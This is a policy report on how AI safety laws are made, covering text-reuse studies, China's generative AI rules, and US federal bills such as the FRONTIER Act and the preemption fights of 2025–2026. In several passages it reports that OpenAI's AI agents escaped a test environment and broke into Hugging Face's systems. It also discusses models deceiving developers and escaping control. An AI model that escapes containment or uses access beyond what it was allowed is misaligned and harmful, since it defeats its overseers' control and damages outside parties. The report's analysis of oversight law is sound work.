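The study used only the latest version of each bill, so it can't show when a passage was added or what it replaced. For bills longer than 5,000 words, it kept only the parts near certain AI-related terms. The ACLU also campaigns on these issues and has a stake in how people interpret the results.

Researchers usually look for copying by counting the word sequences that two documents share. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) applied this method to states' advice for schools and found 6,239 ten-word phrases in common with guidance from TeachAI, an education initiative, along with 88 pairs of nearly identical sentences. A single copied sentence of 30 words contains 21 overlapping ten-word phrases, so the first figure is much larger than the number of copied passages. The method can still reveal borrowing that a state never acknowledged.

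*Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) proposes that AI agents search a database of bills and calculate these similarities automatically. That would save a lot of work, but text matching only finds words that legislators added, so it would miss the deletions that companies often want. For example, searching the final SB 53 for a trade association's phrases would not reveal that the audit clause had been deleted. To find such changes, researchers would have to break each letter into separate requests and check each request against the drafts from before and after the letter arrived.

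### Bargaining without elections in China

Chinese officials also bargain over AI rules, although they don't face competitive elections. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describes the process as a funnel. Practical problems and Communist Party ideology limit what is possible, scholars and companies supply many of the ideas, and government agencies write the rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which supervises online content, has led much of this work. Sheehan also credits the internet company Tencent with helping to popularise "deep synthesis", the neutral term that Chinese regulations use for deepfakes and similar content.

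In April 2023 the agency published draft rules on generative AI that would have required companies to guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data. The final version, published in July, required them only to take effective measures to improve the data's truth and accuracy. It also exempted systems that companies did not offer to the public. In a 2024 follow-up, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan connects the softer rules with open criticism from scholars and companies and pressure inside the government to support economic growth.

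Chinese companies can warn that strict rules will leave China behind the United States, though they can't threaten to fund an opponent at the next election. Agencies with different goals must also agree with each other, and seven of them issued the final rules. The change on training data has a good technical explanation, since no company could guarantee that billions of web pages are true. The change also saved companies a great deal of trouble, so officials could have made it because the technical argument convinced them or because they wanted to help the industry.

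### Persuasion or pressure?

When legislators adopt a company's wording, it can be hard to tell whether they learned something or gave in to pressure. This difficulty affects nearly all research on influence over AI rules, because the companies with the most expertise also have the most at stake. Dickinson notes that legislators who know they lack expertise turn to dominant technology companies for help. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues about a hearing where experts from a cryptocurrency exchange mixed "genuinely helpful information" with points that served the company.

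One way to separate the influence of technical merit from that of companies' financial interests is to compare requests that are equally good technically but save companies different amounts of money. Engineers with no ties to the industry would rate how each request affects safety, without knowing who made it or whether it succeeded. Suppose they judge that 80 requests make no difference to safety, and that 40 of these would save companies a little money and the other 40 would save them a lot. If legislators adopt 10 of the first group and 24 of the second, technical merit can't explain the difference between the 25% and 60% success rates.

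This still wouldn't prove that companies used pressure, because a legislator who cared only about the public would also prefer the cheaper of two equally safe rules. A better comparison would keep the total cost the same and change only who pays. For example, a bill might require an outside laboratory to test each new frontier model for $2 million. The developer could pay, or the state could pay from general taxes. The test would be identical, so a company's technical knowledge wouldn't help legislators choose between the two. If legislators regularly moved such costs to taxpayers because companies asked, pressure would be a much better explanation than technical persuasion.

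Researchers could also follow one technical argument through several states. A sound argument should work about as well in a state with few AI jobs as in California, while a threat to move jobs elsewhere should work much better in California. But states copy each other's laws, so researchers would need to focus on decisions made before another state had set an example.

There are so few frontier safety statutes that a single deal can decide many of the 80 requests at once, so the requests would not be independent cases. Finding independent engineers may also be hard. At a conference on fairness in computing, one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees asked a small group of critics of corporate influence whether they had ever been affiliated with the AI company DeepMind, and a large share said yes. Any private threats would also be missing from the letters.

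## Congress, 2025 to December 2026: preemption, incidents and an election

A company that objects to state AI laws can fight them in each legislature or ask Congress to override them all, which is called preemption. In 2025 the Trump administration backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a large tax and spending package. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on removing the moratorium, and the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed.

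The moratorium would have stopped states from regulating AI and put no federal safety duties in place of state rules. The vote shows that almost no senator would defend preemption on those terms, but it doesn't show how many would accept it in exchange for federal rules.

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order instead. A president can't repeal state laws, so the order directed the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. The office of Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, replied that "only Congress can establish a national framework that preempts state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

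### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 two House members, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed preemption in exchange for safety duties. Their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They would also have to disclose the results of their risk assessments before releasing a model. Licensed private auditors would check their compliance every six months, and fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

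The federal draft borrowed heavily from SB 53, the California law it proposed to override. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft defined catastrophic risk with SB 53's figures of more than 50 people killed or injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that developers would have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger, which are also California's deadlines.

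For three years, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still have regulated how people use AI. For example, a state could have banned chatbots from posing as doctors, but it couldn't have made a developer test a model for dangerous knowledge during training. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". State attorneys general would have enforced the new federal duties, but no state could have made them stricter. The federal audits and disclosure rules would have expired along with the preemption unless Congress renewed them, so neither side could have kept only the part it wanted by blocking a renewal.

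Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft, while unions and consumer groups opposed it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission, including Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

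### From one draft to 11 bills

The House sends a bill to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it. The June draft covered research funding, cybersecurity, school lessons and job training as well as AI safety, so up to eight committees could have claimed jurisdiction. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), its drafters therefore split it into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. The Science Committee approved its share in July. The safety rules went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23.

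The split may also have affected the safety bill's contents. The June draft protected whistleblowers, but the FRONTIER Act gives employees no route for reporting violations, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out. Employment law normally belongs to a different House committee, so the omission may be due more to procedure than to opposition to whistleblowers.

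| Point of form | Great American AI Act, June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | All developers above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for two larger groups |
| Usual deadline after an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Main duties | Safety framework and disclosure of risks before release | The same |
| Who checks | Licensed auditors, every six months | Annual audits for large developers; licensed evaluators as well for very large ones |
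| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation per day | The same, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| State laws that give way | Laws on AI development, for three years | New duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting |

The preemption clause became much narrower. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June draft, then supported the bill. The clause covers only "new" state obligations, which leaves some doubt about existing laws. But the office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois safety statutes as the clause's targets. The summary also gives no expiry date, so the narrower restriction might have lasted longer.

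The shorter reporting deadline could easily be mistaken for a reaction to events. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Further disclosures about OpenAI and Anthropic models followed. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the change to 72 hours probably wise given that week's events.

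But copying from the states explains the new deadline in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) better than the breach does. The bill is time-stamped 10:56 a.m. on July 22, the morning after the disclosure. Its deadline and the wording on what triggers it match those that Illinois had borrowed from New York. The bill's annual audit clause also repeats Illinois's wording on senior personnel and lets companies restrict auditors' note-taking. Illinois had enacted that text on July 6.

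The new coverage test has two higher levels. A developer is "large" if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion. A company with annual revenue of $300 million that had spent $2 billion on AI would need a safety framework and an annual audit, whereas SB 53 gives it only basic duties. But a start-up that had spent $3 billion and had no revenue would have only basic duties under the federal bill, however powerful its model.

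A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these thresholds but not lower them. Yet the bill also requires this official to consider improvements in algorithms, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold.

### Private evaluators and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act separates two kinds of check. An auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own plan, while an evaluator, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, would judge whether a very large developer's plan was good enough. If a company promised to run one test of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, and ran it properly, it could pass the audit, but the evaluator might still find that one test was too few.

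The evaluator would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. Part of this work is technical, such as estimating how much the model would help someone build a weapon. But deciding how much medical progress would justify a small chance of mass death is a value judgement, and the bill would leave much of it to a private firm.

To get a licence, an evaluator would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and the government could revoke the licence if that changed. A congressional watchdog would also report every year on evaluators' independence. But each developer would hire its own evaluator, as steamboat owners paid their own inspectors after 1838, so an evaluator might be lenient to keep a client.

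The bill also protects evaluators from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by an evaluator's willful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of that term from a federal public health law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency treatments. There is a practical case for some protection, since few firms would evaluate frontier models if one honest mistake could bankrupt them. But the rule would also protect careless firms, so the threat of losing a licence would have to provide most of the deterrence that lawsuits provide in other professions.

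The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. None of the three state laws gives an official this power.

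The supervising office looked weak for such a large job. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, objected that the bill created the Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions, even though this official would have to write the rules, license the evaluators and handle the reports. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, whereas the president nominates most under secretaries and the Senate must confirm them.

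### Did any law require OpenAI to report the breach?

OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office about the July breach, but it is uncertain whether any AI law required it to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a mismatch in the EU rules. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" involving the most powerful models, but the Act defines the term only for AI systems, as an incident that leads to death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

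The breach could plausibly count only as harm to property, but the Act seems to mean physical property. Legislators never adapted the definition to general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice, which OpenAI had signed, also count serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court.

Another difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and the model most responsible for the breach was an internal one that OpenAI didn't intend to release. A model that OpenAI released publicly that month was also involved, which gave the company a firmer reason to report. The institute thinks courts should read the reporting duty broadly, in light of its purpose. It also notes that OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in May to the AI Office, so whether an incident gets reported may depend largely on how the company reads the law.

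SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the incident. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer, but only if the deception shows a material increase in catastrophic risk, which a developer can't easily judge. It is also unclear whether OpenAI trained the internal model with more than 10^26 operations. New York copied these definitions, so its law will have a similar gap when it takes effect.

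Governor Newsom has since ordered a state agency to recommend amendments that would cover loss of control even when no one is injured. The Institute for Law & AI suggests requiring developers to report observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is harmed. It also suggests extending this reporting duty to models below the compute threshold.

The FRONTIER Act already counts unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and loss of control over such a model, as incidents even if nobody is hurt. On this point the federal bill was stricter than the state laws it would have displaced, so preemption would have done the public little harm at first. It would have done more harm later, if a state had learned from an incident and wanted to impose a duty that Congress had not thought of.

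### The revisions of November 19

On November 19, two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast reported that it would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones, "to create a federal floor". Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that the new version would also expand incident reporting. Developers would face disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

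A federal floor is easy to apply when state and federal laws differ only by a number. If federal law allowed 72 hours for an incident report, a state could still require one within 24 hours, but federal law would override a state's 15-day deadline. A floor is harder to apply when the laws use different methods. Illinois requires a yearly audit of compliance, while the July bill would also have had licensed evaluators judge the safety plans of a few very large companies. Courts might have to decide which system protects people better, and companies would have good reason to bring those cases.

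On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs, a Democrat, called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" and complained that companies' models "break out of test environments". Maloy, a Utah Republican, welcomed that it left room for her state's own safeguards.

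### Disclosures or election?

Two events could explain why the November texts differed from the earlier ones. The public had learned that AI agents had attacked outside systems during tests, and voters had given Democrats control of both chambers from January. A Senate draft helps to separate their effects because it was in progress after the first disclosures but before the election.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led the negotiations. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) recounts a September Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, about their draft. Under the draft, AI companies would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. But the draft would still override state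 AI laws.

| Text | After the first disclosure? | After the election? | Stricter state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June 4 | No | No | Overridden if they regulate AI development |
| FRONTIER Act, July 23 | Yes, by two days | No | New duties barred in three areas |
| Senate draft, September | Yes | No | Overridden |
| Trahan's revision, November 19 | Yes | Yes | Remain in force |
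| SAFE AI Act outline, November 19 | Yes | Yes | Remain in force |

This pattern suggests that the disclosures increased support for stronger federal duties and that the election made it easier to protect state laws. Other proposals from before the election support the point about the disclosures. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill because of the Hugging Face breach (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In September, Representative Josh Gottheimer announced a bill that would make developers submit powerful models to the National Security Agency for review before release.

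Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act is a more ambiguous case. He and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to slow or shut down the most powerful systems. But it covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured tests, so it would not have covered the breach as OpenAI described it. Someone drafting a bill in response to that breach probably would not have written those limits. The sponsors more likely already had the text and saw the disclosure as a good time to introduce it, which fits the prediction that shocks affect timing more than content.

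The election plausibly explains part of the change. In June, Trahan was in the minority and needed a Republican partner to move any bill, and preemption was part of the deal. Once Democrats had won the House, she needed Obernolte much less. But she had already accepted narrower preemption in July, after seven weeks of comments from outside groups, so the election may have sped up a change that was under way. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act also shows that protecting state laws isn't only a Democratic position.

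Five texts can't establish either effect. Different people wrote them, and Cruz and Thune might have kept preemption after any election. The Senate draft is known only through anonymous sources, and no text had appeared when Reuters described it. The disclosures and the election may also not be independent. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Some of these voters may have been reacting to the disclosures, but others were probably thinking of electricity bills, since voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres.

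A new draft from the same three senators, including Thune and Cruz, would be a better test. If it left stricter state laws in force, the election would look more important.

A bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress is further evidence that stronger duties and preemption can go together. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), published two days after the election, reports that the bill would require outside evaluation of models and let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous one. It would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. A company that operates nationwide could reasonably accept stricter federal rules in return for a single set of rules.

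### Voluntary commitments and the bills' prospects

The White House had preferred voluntary measures. On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit. The accord covers some of the same subjects as the FRONTIER Act but has no legal force. A company that refused an audit would mainly risk embarrassment, whereas under the bill it could be fined for each day it refused.

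Trump signed an executive order on June 2 that also relied on voluntary cooperation. It told agencies to set up a system through which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before sharing it with other partners. Gottheimer's bill, which he introduced with the Republican Mike Lawler on November 10, would make a 30-day review compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway.

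Gottheimer also argues that private evaluators lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government testers. This objection is strongest for weapons, where a good test may depend on classified information, and weaker for checking whether a company follows its own plan. Negotiators in the Senate talks also disagreed about who should run the tests, and Klobuchar wanted government experts involved.

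None of these bills had become law by the start of December 2026. In September, Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. By November 26, Trahan had not published the text of her revised bill, and the SAFE AI Act was only an outline. Lieu wanted Congress to pass his shutdown bill before the session ended, and he was drafting a broader bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, with its own federal floor.

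New proposals kept appearing. On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would let the government block unsafe models. It might also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using powerful new models to develop their successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI.

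Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, enough to set the agenda. But most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Trahan may be able to get a federal floor through the House without Obernolte, but she will need other Republicans to make it law.
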